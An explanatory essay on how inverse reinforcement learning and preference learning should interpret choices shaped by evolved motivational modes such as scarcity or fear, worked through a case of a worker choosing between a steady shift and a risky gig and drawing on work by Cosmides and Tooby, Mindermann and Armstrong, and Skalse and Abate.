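# Learning human values from choices that depend on evolved motivational modes

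## Modes, and how machines infer values from choices

Value learning uses records of people's choices to work out what they want, so that a machine can act on it. The two main methods are inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's aims from observed behavior, and preference learning, which fits scores to people's picks between options and is a step in training most chat assistants. People often choose differently when they are short of money, frightened, competing for status or siding with a group, and evolutionary psychologists trace many of these shifts to motivational systems that natural selection built. Both methods have to treat such choices as evidence, but there is no agreement on what they are evidence of.

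Suppose a woman lives on casual work, and each week she can choose either a steady shift that pays 50 or a gig that pays 100 with probability 0.4 and otherwise nothing. She takes the shift when she has 200 in savings, but takes the gig when she has no savings and rent of 80 is due.

The jobs are the same in both weeks. The gig pays 40 on average, ten less than the shift, but it can pay 100, which covers the rent, while the shift's 50 does not. Taking the gig would look like a bad gamble to someone who didn't know about the rent. If a machine has to pick jobs for her and has a record of the jobs she took, what should it conclude she wants?

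### Modes and triggers

A mode is a temporary state that shifts attention, motivation and choice together. The cue or bodily condition that starts it is its trigger. Triggers might include a rent notice, low blood sugar, footsteps on an empty street, a public snub or the sight of a rival group's colors. Someone who orders soup because the day is cold has changed one preference, whereas a mode also changes what a person notices, how far ahead they plan and how they weigh risks.

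Much of the theory behind this comes from the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby. Their *Evolutionary Psychology and the Emotions* (2000) starts from a problem of coordination. On their account, the mind holds many specialized programs, for finding food, choosing mates, sleeping or watching for predators, and these would interfere with one another if they all ran at once. Sleeping and fleeing from a lion, for example, need opposite settings for the heart, attention and muscles. They propose that emotions are programs that switch some of the others off, switch some on and adjust the rest. Each emotion has a detector for a situation that recurred throughout human ancestry, that gave recognizable cues and in which mistakes were harmful. When the detector is triggered, the emotion puts the whole system into what they call a mode of operation.

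Their worked example is a person alone at night who notices signs that something is stalking her. She becomes better at hearing creaks and rustling, and she needs less evidence before she responds as if to a threat, which causes more false alarms. Safety becomes more important than her other goals. Her hunger fades, she stops thinking about charming a potential mate, and she plans only for the present. She also categorizes her surroundings differently. A familiar route that she usually finds comfortable now seems dangerous, although the route itself hasn't changed, and she notices a hallway closet or the branches of a tree as places to hide.

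These detectors are tuned to the consequences of error as well as to what is most likely true. Cosmides and Tooby argue that a well-built decision rule would usually avoid walking under a tree that might conceal a predator, even at 98 percent odds that the tree is empty, because a detour uses only a few calories and the error would be fatal. They add that the programs respond to the old cues whether or not those cues still signal danger. A response that was well designed for the ancestral past can therefore be a poor guide on a well-lit street, and the evolutionary explanation alone does not settle whether to call it a mistake.

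Cosmides and Tooby say that an emotion program can reset, among other things, both the values a person places on outcomes and her estimates of probability. For the woman with the rent due, the approaching deadline might make 100 worth more to her, which would change what she wants, or it might make a chance of 0.4 feel like 0.7, which would mean she has misjudged the gig. Either change would lead her to take the gig, so the recorded choice is the same. Asking her which change occurred may not help much, since on this theory people can be in an emotion mode without being aware of it.

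In much of the account, Cosmides and Tooby infer what the mind should contain from what natural selection should have built. They cite experiments for some effects, including fear conditioning. They present others, such as an influence of fear on reasoning about precautions, as predictions they were testing at the time.

### Which modes there are

The best-known list comes from the fundamental motives framework, which Douglas Kenrick, Steven Neuberg, Vladas Griskevicius and colleagues developed. In *Fundamental motives*, Griskevicius and Kenrick (2013) name seven motives, each tied to a social challenge that human ancestors faced repeatedly: evading physical harm, avoiding disease, making friends, attaining status, acquiring a mate, keeping that mate and caring for family. External cues such as an angry face, darkness or a scary film can activate a motive, and so can internal cues such as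 hormonal changes. The active motive then changes both what a person prefers and how she decides. In one set of experiments they review, people watching a crime-filled program were drawn to products advertised as best-selling and put off by the same products advertised as unique, while people watching a romantic program tended to have the opposite preferences. The evidence on how reliably cues change people's choices is mixed. Where they do, the same person can make inconsistent choices an hour apart without having changed her mind about anything.

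Kenrick (2010), revising Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs, distinguished three things that he thought Maslow's work often conflated: a motive's evolutionary function, when in life it develops, and the priority it takes when some immediate input triggers it. Modes belong to the third of these and can be brief, so a person who cares about status all her life might be in a status mode for only ten minutes.

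The largest body of data on the seven motives concerns how much people care about each one over their lives. *Fundamental social motives measured across forty-two cultures in two waves* (Pick, Ko and colleagues, 2022) reports questionnaire data from 15,915 people in 42 countries. The questionnaire has 66 items in 11 subscales of six, because some motives are split into parts. Affiliation, for instance, is divided into enjoying groups, wanting independence and fearing exclusion. People rate from 1 to 7 how far they agree with statements such as "I think about how to protect myself from dangerous people." Before the pandemic, average self-protection scores ranged from 3.59 in Germany to 5.52 in Uganda. Across all countries in that wave, people rated keeping a partner (5.69) and caring for family (5.66) far above finding a new mate (3.41).

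The second wave ran from April to November 2020, during the pandemic, so it served as a rough, unplanned test of whether a threat triggers a motive. Average disease avoidance was 4.61, up from 4.02 in the earlier wave, while status hardly changed (4.56, from 4.60). Disease avoidance rose from 4.05 to 5.13 in the United States, but only from 4.54 to 4.57 in China. The overall pattern fits the idea that a threat of infection raises one motive and leaves others alone, but the evidence is weak. Pick and colleagues used convenience samples, many of them students or paid online workers, and they questioned different people in each wave, in sets of countries that only partly overlapped. A pandemic lasting months is also very different from a cue that starts a temporary state. The data do support the conclusion that people in very different societies can report on these concerns, and that the levels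 vary.

The questionnaire's links to other traits are less reliable. Moshkforoush's *Correlations of Fundamental Social Motives with Personality Measures and Life History Variables* repeated an earlier study that had linked the motives to personality, age, sex and childhood environment. Between a third and a half of the effect sizes replicated. FORRT's *Individual differences in fundamental social motives*, an entry in a public register of replications, lists the result as mixed.

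The woman with the rent due seems to be in a scarcity mode, which is not on the list of seven. Griskevicius and Kenrick treat nourishment and shelter as needs that humans share with all other animals, and place them below the social challenges. Pick and colleagues likewise used separate questions to measure whether people had enough food, water, safety, warmth and housing, and asked them in only some of the countries. Cosmides and Tooby, by contrast, see no principled reason to separate drives like hunger from other emotion programs. They include being in a depleted nutritional state among their recurrent situations, with low blood sugar as its cue. *Psychometric Analysis of a Postulated Set of Evolved Human Motives* lists 15 kinds of end-states, including nutritious food and recognition of status.

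Rent has no ancestral counterpart, so even where food is on the list, the idea of a scarcity mode in people assumes that a shortage of money engages some of the same mechanisms as a shortage of food. Research on this assumption comes mostly from behavioral ecology and from the economics and psychology of poverty.

Coalition mode, the state in which a person thinks and chooses as a member of one group facing another, also comes partly from other sources. The closest of the seven motives is affiliation, but wanting friends is different from wanting one's side to win. *Toward a comprehensive taxonomy of human motives* describes a scheme by the psychologist Daphne Bugental that separates the two, with a domain for coalitional groups, whose task is to defend and acquire shared resources and territory. *Navigating Motivation* (Chierchia, Przyrembel and colleagues, 2021) reviews psychology, neurobiology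 and economics and proposes another list of seven motives. That list includes resource-seeking, and it puts cooperation within a group and punishment of outsiders under affiliation.

These lists are working classifications, and they disagree too much for any of them to be treated as an inventory of parts found in the brain. For scarcity, threat, status and coalition, researchers have both an evolutionary argument and experiments on choice, which is reason enough to ask how a machine should interpret these states.

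### Why creatures want things other than fitness

Even if selection shaped these motives, the woman's wants are not means to an underlying goal of reproductive success. Sotala (2016) explains in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* that an organism cannot observe how its actions affect its lifetime fitness, so it cannot pursue fitness directly. Evolution can instead supply a reward for things that tended to go with fitness.

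Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, made this idea exact. A reward function is a rule that assigns a number to each situation or action, standing for how much the agent wants it. Take an agent that learns from reward, a range of environments in which it might live, and a fitness function F that gives a number to any complete life history h. Install a candidate reward function r in the agent, let it live in each environment, and average the fitness of the histories that result. The optimal reward function is the candidate with the highest average:

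r* = the r that maximizes E[F(h)]

The definition does not require r* to resemble F, and in their simulations it did not. One simulation puts the agent on a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent gains one unit of fitness for each time step on which it is not hungry. Drinking adds no fitness itself, but a thirsty agent cannot eat, and an agent that has drunk becomes thirsty again with probability 0.1 at each step. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. The best one gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty, −0.01 for being hungry but not thirsty, 1.0 for being thirsty but not hungry, and 0.5 for being neither. Reward functions based on fitness alone did much worse, and every function that beat the best of these penalized thirst. The penalty also had to be about the right size, because some functions made relief from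 thirst so rewarding that the agents ate too seldom.

So the successful agent wants water for its own sake, even though water has no fitness value in its world. An observer who said the agent "really" wants fitness would be confusing the reason it has its reward function with what the function contains. Griskevicius and Kenrick make the same distinction with a colleague who buys a chocolate brownie. She wants the brownie because a taste for sugar and fat once helped people survive, but that survival benefit is not a further thing she wants.

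A second simulation shows how much the reward can differ from the payoff. Food comes in boxes, but in one version the boxes contain no food for the first half of the agent's life. The best reward function still rewards a hungry agent for opening them. Agents with this reward function spend their early life in what looks like play, and are ready to eat as soon as food appears.

The environment also affects which proxies evolve. *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024) describes a simulation in which reward functions evolve through births and deaths. Scarcer food and periodic relocation of the food led to smaller rewards for movement, and too much food stopped the evolution. Rewards for less important foods were less stable than those for normal food. A creature that moves somewhere new keeps the proxies that evolved under earlier conditions.

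Another feature of the water experiment bears on the woman and her two jobs. The best reward function takes hunger and thirst as inputs and stays fixed for the agent's whole life, yet the agent walks toward water at one moment and away from it the next. A change in behavior between two bodily states therefore does not prove that the reward function has changed. The same function may have had the bodily state as an input all along.

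### From choices back to rewards

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes down a reward function, and a program learns by trial and error which behavior collects the most reward. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts instead with behavior, such as a driver's routes or a worker's jobs, and looks for a reward function that would explain it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published the first algorithms for this problem in 2000. IRL is appealing because people are bad at writing down everything they care about, but they show a lot of it by what they do.

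People also slip, get distracted and try things out, so a method that expected perfect choices would fail on the first odd one. The usual remedy is the Boltzmann choice rule, under which better options are more likely and worse ones remain possible:

P(a) = exp(β R(a)) / sum over all options b of exp(β R(b))

Here R(a) is the reward of option a (in tasks that unfold over many steps, the total reward expected to follow from it), and β sets how closely choice follows reward. At β = 0 the person picks at random, and when β is large she takes the best option nearly every time. If the rewards of the two jobs are their average pay, 50 for the shift and 40 for the gig, and β is 0.1, then the exponents are 5 and 4, and the probability of choosing the shift is e⁵ / (e⁵ + e⁴), or about 0.73. To learn from choices, the machine searches for the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable.

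Preference learning dispenses with behavior over time and asks for comparisons. In the training of a language model, people see two answers to the same request and pick the better one. A second model learns to give each answer a score that predicts these picks, and further training pushes the language model toward answers that score well. The standard link between scores and picks is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If options i and j have scores s(i) and s(j), then

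P(i over j) = exp(s(i)) / (exp(s(i)) + exp(s(j)))

This is the Boltzmann rule for two options, with β included in the scale of the scores. Under this rule, the gap between two scores is the logarithm of the odds of choosing one option over the other. If the woman takes the shift in 55 weeks out of 100, the fitted gap is ln(55/45), or about 0.20, which is a slight preference for the shift.

The same 100 weeks can be split by whether she had savings. In the 50 weeks when she did, she took the shift 45 times, a gap of ln(45/5), or about 2.2, in favor of the shift. In the other 50, when the rent was due and she had nothing, she took the shift 10 times, a gap of about 1.4 in favor of the gig. The pooled gap of 0.20 doesn't describe her in either state. It also depends on how often she happened to be in each one. If she had had savings in 80 of the weeks and none in 20, and had behaved the same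 way in each state, she would have taken the shift 76 times and the fitted gap would have been about 1.15. The machine would have inferred a much stronger preference for steady work, even though only the number of weeks in which she had savings had changed.

The problem arises because R(a) and s(i) each assign an option a single number, and the fit uses that number for every choice in the record, whatever state the chooser was in. Neither formula requires this. Sotala describes the standard notion of a preference as a function of the states of both the agent and the world, so the definition can include an empty bank account or a fright. An IRL system can likewise treat savings as part of the situation, if someone recorded them and the designer thought they should be included. Even then, a machine that can distinguish the two kinds of week still needs a way to interpret the difference.

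A machine could interpret a worker's choices in several ways if she picks a gig when her account is empty and the rent is due, but a shift when she has savings. On one view, both choices reveal her values equally well. Others treat such choices as biased, meaning that they systematically fail to serve what she wants, and think the machine should correct for this. The choices may instead reflect conditional preferences, where she prefers the gig when she is short of money and the shift when she has savings, and neither choice is an error. Or what the machine should learn may depend on which choice she approves of on reflection, in which case it would need her judgment first.

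## Why choices alone cannot settle the question

No record of the woman's jobs, however long, can decide among these views by itself. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Mindermann and Armstrong, 2018) proves a general version of this claim for a machine that assumes nothing about how good people are at getting what they want. The machine in the proof already knows what a person would do in every possible situation, so more data about their choices wouldn't help.

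### Behavior as a planner applied to a reward function

Mindermann and Armstrong describe a person by her reward function R and a planner p, which turns R into behavior and contains all her skills, habits and errors. Her behavior, written π, is a rule that gives an action for every situation. A pair (p, R) is a decomposition of π if the planner, applied to the reward function, reproduces the behavior exactly:

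p(R) = π

The machine observes the behavior π and has to infer the planner p and the reward function R. But for any behavior and any reward function, some planner produces that behavior when given that reward function. To prove this, let p be the planner that outputs π whatever reward function it receives. Then p(R) = π for every R. So the woman's record is compatible with a love of steady work, a love of gambling or a wish to lose her home.

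An assistant that acts on the wrong reward function can do a lot of damage. Regret is the reward that the best policy would have collected minus the reward that the chosen policy did collect. Mindermann and Armstrong carry over a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which holds for any policy π that the machine might follow:

max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R)

In words, some reward function gives the machine's policy at least half the largest possible regret. A single choice between the shift and the gig shows where the half comes from. If rewards run from −1 to 1, the largest regret is 2, when the machine picks a job worth −1 to her and the other is worth 1. A machine that always picks the shift risks a regret of 2. Flipping a coin lowers the worst expected regret to 1, and no other rule does better. Since her record excludes no reward function, studying it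 doesn't lower the worst expected regret any further.

Three decompositions fit any behavior at all, and Mindermann and Armstrong call them degenerate:

- The reward function is zero everywhere and the planner ignores it. The woman wants nothing and takes her jobs anyway.
- The reward function gives 1 to whatever she does in each situation and 0 to everything else, and the planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward. She wants to do exactly what she does, and never errs.
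- The reward function gives −1 to whatever she does and 0 to everything else, and the planner picks the action with the lowest reward. She hates every choice she makes.

A sensible decomposition also has a mirror image. Define the reversed planner −p by −p(R) = p(−R). Then −p(−R) = p(R) = π, because the two minus signs cancel. In the sensible account, she wants money and a home and pursues them with some skill. In the mirror image, she wants poverty and eviction but is so bad at pursuing them that she keeps earning money. Both accounts predict every job she takes. An assistant that had the reversed reward function and planned better than she does would get her evicted.

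### Why a preference for simple explanations does not help

Scientists who have too many hypotheses usually favor the simple ones. Mindermann and Armstrong measure the simplicity of a decomposition by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. A short program can produce the behavior from any decomposition by applying the planner to the reward function, so no decomposition can be much simpler than the behavior. A short program can also produce each degenerate pair from the behavior. For example, it can wrap the behavior in a planner that ignores its input, then add a reward function that is always zero. The complexity of the degenerate pairs is therefore within some constant c of that of the simplest decomposition. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward function also adds at most c, so a sensible pair and its mirror image are about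 equally simple.

The size of c depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the single symbol 0 stands for the correct account of human psychology and every rival account takes a million lines. Mindermann and Armstrong exclude such languages by counting a language as reasonable only if their operations (attaching a zero, reversing the signs, searching for the best action and so on) never lengthen a program by more than c, for a c "that we feel is intuitively low enough". Ordinary languages seem to meet this condition easily, since a search for the best action needs only a short loop, but they put no number on c. In the published NIPS 2018 reviews, one reviewer of the submitted version asked for an upper bound, because a large constant would put an enormous number of pairs among the "simplest".

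The remaining step is the conjecture that a sensible decomposition is more complex than the degenerate ones. A sensible decomposition has to specify which choices are mistakes and how large each mistake is. Mindermann and Armstrong's example is anchoring, in which the last digits of people's social security numbers shift what they will pay for goods, and seem to shift it more for chocolate than for wine. The decomposition must specify how much of each price is error, and people don't agree on such things. Slovic and Tversky found in 1974 that people disagreed about the rational answer to the Allais paradox, a puzzle about choosing between lotteries, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

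The weakest step is the assumption that sensible pairs are more complex than the behavior, because the evidence shows only that they are complex. The shortest program for human behavior may be one that computes it from a sensible planner and reward function. The degenerate pairs, which contain the behavior as an ingredient, would then be slightly longer, and a strict search for the shortest program would find the sensible pair first. The reviewer who had asked about the constant found the paper's defense of this assumption convincing. I would put less weight on the assumption, but the woman's case doesn't depend on it, because the serious rival accounts of her jobs are all sensible and short.

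Other measures of simplicity have the same problem. In an appendix to the longer version, *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), Mindermann and Armstrong add running time to program length. The zero-reward pair still counts as simple, since it runs about as fast as a program that only produces the behavior. Penalizing the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function also fails, because in each degenerate pair one of the two has almost no complexity.

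The machine lacks a normative assumption, a premise about what counts as a person's good or as an error. Mindermann and Armstrong treat this as a case of David Hume's point that no description of what is implies what ought to be. They also note that people constantly judge one another's wants and mistakes, and often agree, so people must share some normative assumptions that they didn't learn from observation alone. *The Specification Trap* (2025) extends the criticism to IRL as a practice, arguing that designers start with the descriptive claim that behavior roughly maximizes some function, then use that function as a standard for what a machine should do.

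### Three accounts of the shift and the gig

In the earlier example, the woman took the shift nine times in ten when she had savings, but only twice in ten when the rent was due. Three different decompositions give exactly these frequencies as probabilities. All three use the Boltzmann rule with β = 0.22 and, in the weeks with savings, set each job's value to its average pay. The shift averages 50 and the gig 40, and this gap of 10 gives a probability of 0.9 for the shift. In the rent weeks, the gig's value in the rule must be 56.3 instead of 40 to give it a probability of 0.8. The decompositions differ in where the extra 16.3 comes from.

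On one account, she has two reward functions but the same planner in both weeks. When she has savings, winning 100 is worth 100 to her. In a scarcity mode, it is worth 140.8, so a 0.4 chance of winning it is worth 56.3.

In another account, her reward function is always her pay, and only her planner changes. When the rent is due, she acts as if the gig's chance of paying were 0.563 instead of 0.4, so a gig worth 40 seems to her to be worth 56.3.

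On the last account she has one reward function and makes no systematic mistake, but the reward function depends on her savings and her rent. She values her pay, plus 40.8 if she can pay the rent. With 200 in the bank she can pay it whichever job she takes, so the 40.8 cancels out. With nothing in the bank she can pay it only if she takes the gig and it pays, so the gig is worth 0.4 × 140.8, or 56.3 again.

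More weeks of the same kind will never favor one account over another. An assistant, however, would do something different under each:

| Account | Source of the extra 16.3 | What the assistant does when the rent is due |
|---|---|---|
| Two reward functions | A win is worth more to her in this mode | Finds her the gig |
| Planner error | She overrates her chance of winning | Steers her to the shift |
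| Savings and rent in the reward function | The gig might pay the rent | Helps with the rent, then books the shift |

If the savings explanation is right, a loan of 30 would be enough, because together with the shift's 50 it covers the rent of 80. The shift would then be worth 90.8 to her, compared with 56.3 for the gig. If the assistant wrongly assumes planner error and steers her to the shift without a loan, it takes away her only chance of paying the rent. If she is actually misjudging the odds and the assistant supplies the gig, the mistake costs her 10 a week on average.

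Mindermann and Armstrong analyze a case with the same structure, in which a switch, such as a misleading advertisement meant to manipulate, changes a person's behavior and nothing else. In their model, the behavior fits three explanations. The person may be rational, with wants that change with the switch. Her wants may stay constant while the switch makes her plan badly. Or her wants may change and her planning fail, but in a way that happens to serve the new wants. The behavior rules out only a fully rational planner whose wants don't depend on the switch, since she would act the same either way.

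Evolutionary theory is unlikely to settle which planner people have. Mindermann and Armstrong briefly raise the possibility that a bias that looks irrational today might have been the best use of limited thinking across the environments in which humans evolved, so a machine that knew those environments could work out what sort of planner to expect. But they object that this seems extremely difficult in practice, and that it assumes human goals are roughly evolution's goals, which they say is "certainly not the case". Simulations by Singh and colleagues support the second objection, because the most successful agents wanted water even though it added nothing to their fitness. The woman's case raises another difficulty. Even if gambling helped hungry ancestors when a safe return was too small to live on, selection could have produced it either by making a win more attractive or by making a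 win seem more likely. Behavior and fitness would have been the same either way, so the evolutionary explanation doesn't distinguish between the first two rows of the table.

### How far better evidence goes

The theorem allows planners that nobody thinks describe people, such as one that chooses without regard to what the person wants or one that picks the worst option every time. If the machine may consider only planners that choose better options more often than worse ones in every situation, this excludes two of the degenerate pairs and the mirror images, but not the pair in which she wants exactly what she does. It also excludes the planner-error account, on which she takes the worse job in four rent weeks out of five, because so strict a rule assumes there is no systematic bias. If the planner only has to do better than chance across all her weeks together, all three accounts survive.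 Restricting the planner can therefore exclude the absurd cases, but it doesn't help with the choice an assistant has to make.

Economists face a related problem when they infer preferences from sequences of choices. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare their models with IRL. By their count, a full account of someone's rewards, beliefs and patience has 1 + |S|(|A| − 1) + |S|²|A| free numbers, where |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions. For two states and two jobs, that makes 11, and the woman's choice probabilities supply only two. Rawat and Rust also describe a trivial reward function that always fits, the logarithm of each choice's probability. With savings, that gives −0.11 for the shift and −2.30 for the gig. This function reproduces her record perfectly, but it can wrongly predict what she would do if her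 circumstances changed. Preference learning has the same limits. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that Bradley-Terry scores capture only differences between options, and only over the comparisons in the data, so they don't measure welfare without further assumptions.

Changing her circumstances on purpose is more informative. Suppose an experimenter pays the woman's rent but leaves her bank account empty. If her reward function includes the rent, she should go back to the shift nine times in ten. If an empty account puts her in a mode that changes her wants or distorts her sense of the odds, she should keep taking the gig. But paying the rent might also end the mode, and then she should go back to the shift under every explanation. To tell the explanations apart, the experimenter would need separate evidence that the mode had continued.

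The two mode accounts are harder to tell apart. Varying the gig's chance of paying won't distinguish them if she overrates every chance by the same 41 percent, because 1.408 times the chance of winning 100 has the same expected value as the true chance of winning 140.8. This match ends at a true chance of about 0.71, where her felt chance reaches certainty. Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Cao and colleagues that behavior in two sufficiently different environments can determine a reward function up to a constant, but the proof assumes that the kind of planner is known. When it is unknown, as Mindermann and Armstrong point out, watching the person in many more tasks may not resolve the ambiguity.

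She could also explain herself. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves that if two possible worlds would produce the same personal archive, of any length, but call for different actions, any method that uses only the archive will be wrong at least half the time in one of them. So her words help only if she would say different things under different accounts. "I needed the money" fits all three. "I thought I'd probably get paid" favors planner error, provided that she knows what she thought and says so honestly. This is an assumption about how her speech relates to her mind, much like the assumption about how her choices relate to her wants. It may be safer, but the machine can't learn it from the transcript.

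Physiological measurements give more direct evidence of the mechanism behind a choice. Mindermann and Armstrong imagine Alice, who is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house that loses only if he has the last two tens. She calls. She may want his money and have worked out the odds from the cards, or she may want to flatter him by losing and have taken his confidence as a sign that he will win. The call is the same even though she wants opposite things in the two cases. Someone who could observe her decision procedure could tell whether it used the cards or Bob's manner, but only if they already knew what each part of the procedure represented. For the woman with the empty bank account, a brain measure that tracked felt probability separately from felt value could in principle distinguish an inflated chance from an inflated prize. If the prize was inflated, someone would still have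 to decide whether a want that lasts only while her account is empty should guide the assistant. Some researchers would let her preferences about her own preferences decide, but that is also a normative assumption.

### When the assumed planner is slightly wrong

In practice, designers assume a planner, usually the Boltzmann rule, knowing that it describes people only roughly. Such a model is misspecified, and the concern is how much a small misspecification can distort the inferred reward function.

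Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors the standard models tolerate. A model that assumes people always choose optimally tolerates none, while the Boltzmann rule tolerates some. If the aim is only to find the best behavior for someone, the rule tolerates any pattern of noise in which every option has some chance and the best one is still the most likely. If the aim is to rank all the ways she might behave, it tolerates only a wrong value of β. On the planner-error account, the woman's choices fail even the looser condition, because in rent weeks she usually chooses the worse job. A machine using the Boltzmann rule would conclude that she prefers the gig in those weeks.

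Skalse and Abate also found that none of the standard models is robust to a wrong discount rate (how much less people value later rewards than earlier ones) or a wrong model of how actions lead to outcomes. Motivational modes could easily cause both errors. Cosmides and Tooby's stalked woman plans only for the present, so a machine that assumes one discount rate for her whole life will have the wrong rate for that night. Someone who acts as if a 0.4 chance were 0.563 has a different model of outcomes from the one the machine attributes to her.

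*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) showed that a nearly correct discount rate does not guarantee nearly correct results, contrary to what had been presumed. The paper measures the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank all behavior in the same order and 0.5 means that they are nearly unrelated. Any error in the discount rate or the model of outcomes, however small, makes it impossible to guarantee a distance below 0.5 between the true and inferred reward functions. Small changes in behavior can cause errors as large. Someone who takes the shift in 51 weeks out of 100 seems to prefer it slightly to the gig, but taking it in only 49 would reverse the inferred ranking, and the distance measure does not reflect how weak the preference was.

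These are worst cases over all possible reward functions, and Skalse and Abate say that a narrower set might avoid some of them, if it contains the true reward function. Their longer paper, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), cites milder experimental results from Chan and colleagues, who found that wrong models of the chooser can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but that the errors shrink as the models improve. Better psychological models should therefore help, although Skalse and Abate doubt that anyone could remove all misspecification outside very narrow domains.

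More recent work offers guarantees for some kinds of imperfect choosers. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a demonstrator whose behavior fits a reward function close to her true one, for instance because she is slightly mistaken about the task. The learned reward function then carries over to new environments about as well as the demonstrator's own behavior does. This is reassuring when errors are small, but much less so when a motivational mode reverses which job a person usually takes.

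*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) studies people who are still finding out what they like, and assumes only that their average regret falls toward zero with experience. A machine can then identify a person's best action quite well by copying their latest one, but no algorithm can be sure of recovering the full reward function. Recovery becomes possible if the person's choices follow the Boltzmann rule and their estimates converge on the truth, because the frequency of their less favored choices then indicates how much they value them. Without those assumptions, the machine could learn that the woman settles on the gig when her rent is due and still not know how much paying the rent is worth to her, which it would need to know before offering the loan.

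## The view that choices made in a mode reveal values

A machine could most simply take the woman's whole record at face value. She wants steady work when she has savings and a chance at 100 when the rent is due. The machine treats both wants as equally hers, so it finds her the gig in a week when her rent is unpaid. Economists have long treated purchases in much the same way, under the name of revealed preference.

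Taken to its extreme, this view treats every choice a person makes as right by definition. Her reward function is then the degenerate one that assigns 1 to whatever she does, which explains none of her choices and gives no guidance about situations unlike those already observed. A defender of the view has to explain her choices with a smaller set of wants that change less than the choices do.

### Ends that a mode brings forward

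Safety, standing and loyalty are obvious candidates for the values that choices made in a mode reveal, because people care about them even when nothing is pressing. At lunchtime, the stalked woman in Cosmides and Tooby's example also wanted to stay alive, but she had no reason to act on that wish. On this argument, fear leads people to act on a concern they already had.

The argument also casts doubt on calm choices as evidence of values. Savings and a locked door are circumstances too, and they let a person neglect things that matter to her. A machine that saw the woman only when she had savings would never see her give anything up to keep her home, and it might conclude that she didn't much care about it.

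Risky choices may be especially informative. The economist John Harsanyi treated a person's willingness to take sizable risks for something as a sign of how strongly he wants it. *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour* (1977) gives the example of someone who risks his life escaping a despotic government that had barred him from higher education. The woman's gamble can be read the same way. If she picks the job she values more, a win must be worth at least 125 to her, since 0.4 × 125 equals the 50 she gives up. Her pay accounts for 100 of that, so covering the rent must be worth at least 25.

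Strong emotion can also be evidence of what a person values. Russell (2019), in *Human Compatible*, imagines a household robot, Robbie, watching Harriet lose her temper because her daughter Alice won't do her homework. Harriet is angry because she wants Alice to have a better chance in life than she had, and Robbie could learn a great deal about what Harriet wants from her anger. But Russell also imagines Harriet slapping Alice and regretting it immediately. He thinks Robbie should usually attribute the slap to anger and a lack of self-control, which makes it poor evidence of what Harriet wants.

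A mode can draw a person's attention to something she really cares about and still lead her to a choice that serves it badly. It can also make her give that concern too much weight. Suppose the woman values paying the rent at 40.8 when the notice arrives and at 15 on a quiet Sunday. The machine can't work out which number to use just from the fact that she cares about the rent on both days.

### Deep rationality

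Kenrick, Griskevicius and colleagues use the term deep rationality for the idea that choices that look inconsistent can serve consistent biological functions. On this reading, wanting best-selling products after a crime-filled program was a way for the viewers to blend into a crowd when in danger, and wanting unique products after a romantic program was a way to stand out when looking for a mate.

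Similarly, if there is a 98 percent chance that the tree is empty, the detour around it is worth taking whenever it is less than 2 percent as bad as an attack.

Kenrick and Griskevicius present the popular version of the theory in their book *The Rational Animal*. They argue that evolved biases helped people's ancestors survive and reproduce, and still shape decisions that appear irrational, as ASU News reports in *Did evolution make us smarter than we think*. An article in Evonomics calls the 165 supposed human biases "deviations from the wrong model" and compares behavioral economics to astronomy in 1500, when observers were still collecting departures from a mistaken theory.

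Whether such choices are rational depends on the meaning of the word. In 2006 the behavioral ecologist Alex Kacelnik distinguished three meanings:

- Psychologists and philosophers look at the process. A belief or action is rational if the person reached it by sound reasoning.
- Economists look at the pattern of choices. A person is rational if her choices fit together as though she were maximizing a single quantity, however she arrived at them and whatever the quantity is.
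- Biologists look at the result. Behavior is rational if it maximizes inclusive fitness (an animal's own reproduction plus its effect on that of its relatives, weighted by relatedness) across the circumstances in which the species evolved.

Reasoning, consistent choice and adaptive behavior don't always occur together. A bee can forage well without reasoning about anything. An animal that always preferred pebbles to food would be perfectly consistent, but it would starve. Berg and Gigerenzer (2006), in *Peacemaking among inconsistent rationalities*, credit Kacelnik, Schuck-Paim and Pompilio with showing that the economist's axioms are neither necessary nor sufficient for adaptive behavior.

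Kacelnik's distinctions help the revealed-values view in one respect, by showing that the woman's choice of the shift one week and the gig the next doesn't prove she made a mistake. But a designer trying to learn values needs to know whether a choice serves what the chooser wants, and evidence that a choice is adaptive in the biologist's sense is only evidence about fitness.

The theory's evidence also has problems. Collins, in *Kenrick and Griskevicius's The Rational Animal*, recommends the book as an introduction to evolutionary psychology but criticizes its heavy reliance on priming research, in which a brief cue is supposed to change later behavior. It is also easy to think of a function for a choice after seeing it. If the woman had turned down the gig when her rent was due, someone could have explained that as ancestral caution. Deep rationality supports the view only where it predicts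 in advance which way a cue will shift people's choices.

### Who decides which choices count

Suppose a designer distrusts choices made under pressure and deletes every week in which the rent was due. That would remove half of the woman's original record. It would also remove a fifth of the record of a neighbor who was short of money in 20 weeks of 100, and the entire record of someone who never had any savings. The machine would have to infer what the poorest person wanted from the choices of people with more money.

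Defenders of the revealed-values view also object on principle to discarding choices. To write a rule for doing so, the designer has to decide for a person which of her states is the real one. The standard form of the objection is Harsanyi's principle of preference autonomy, which holds that the ultimate criterion of what is good or bad for an individual can only be "his own wants and his own preferences".

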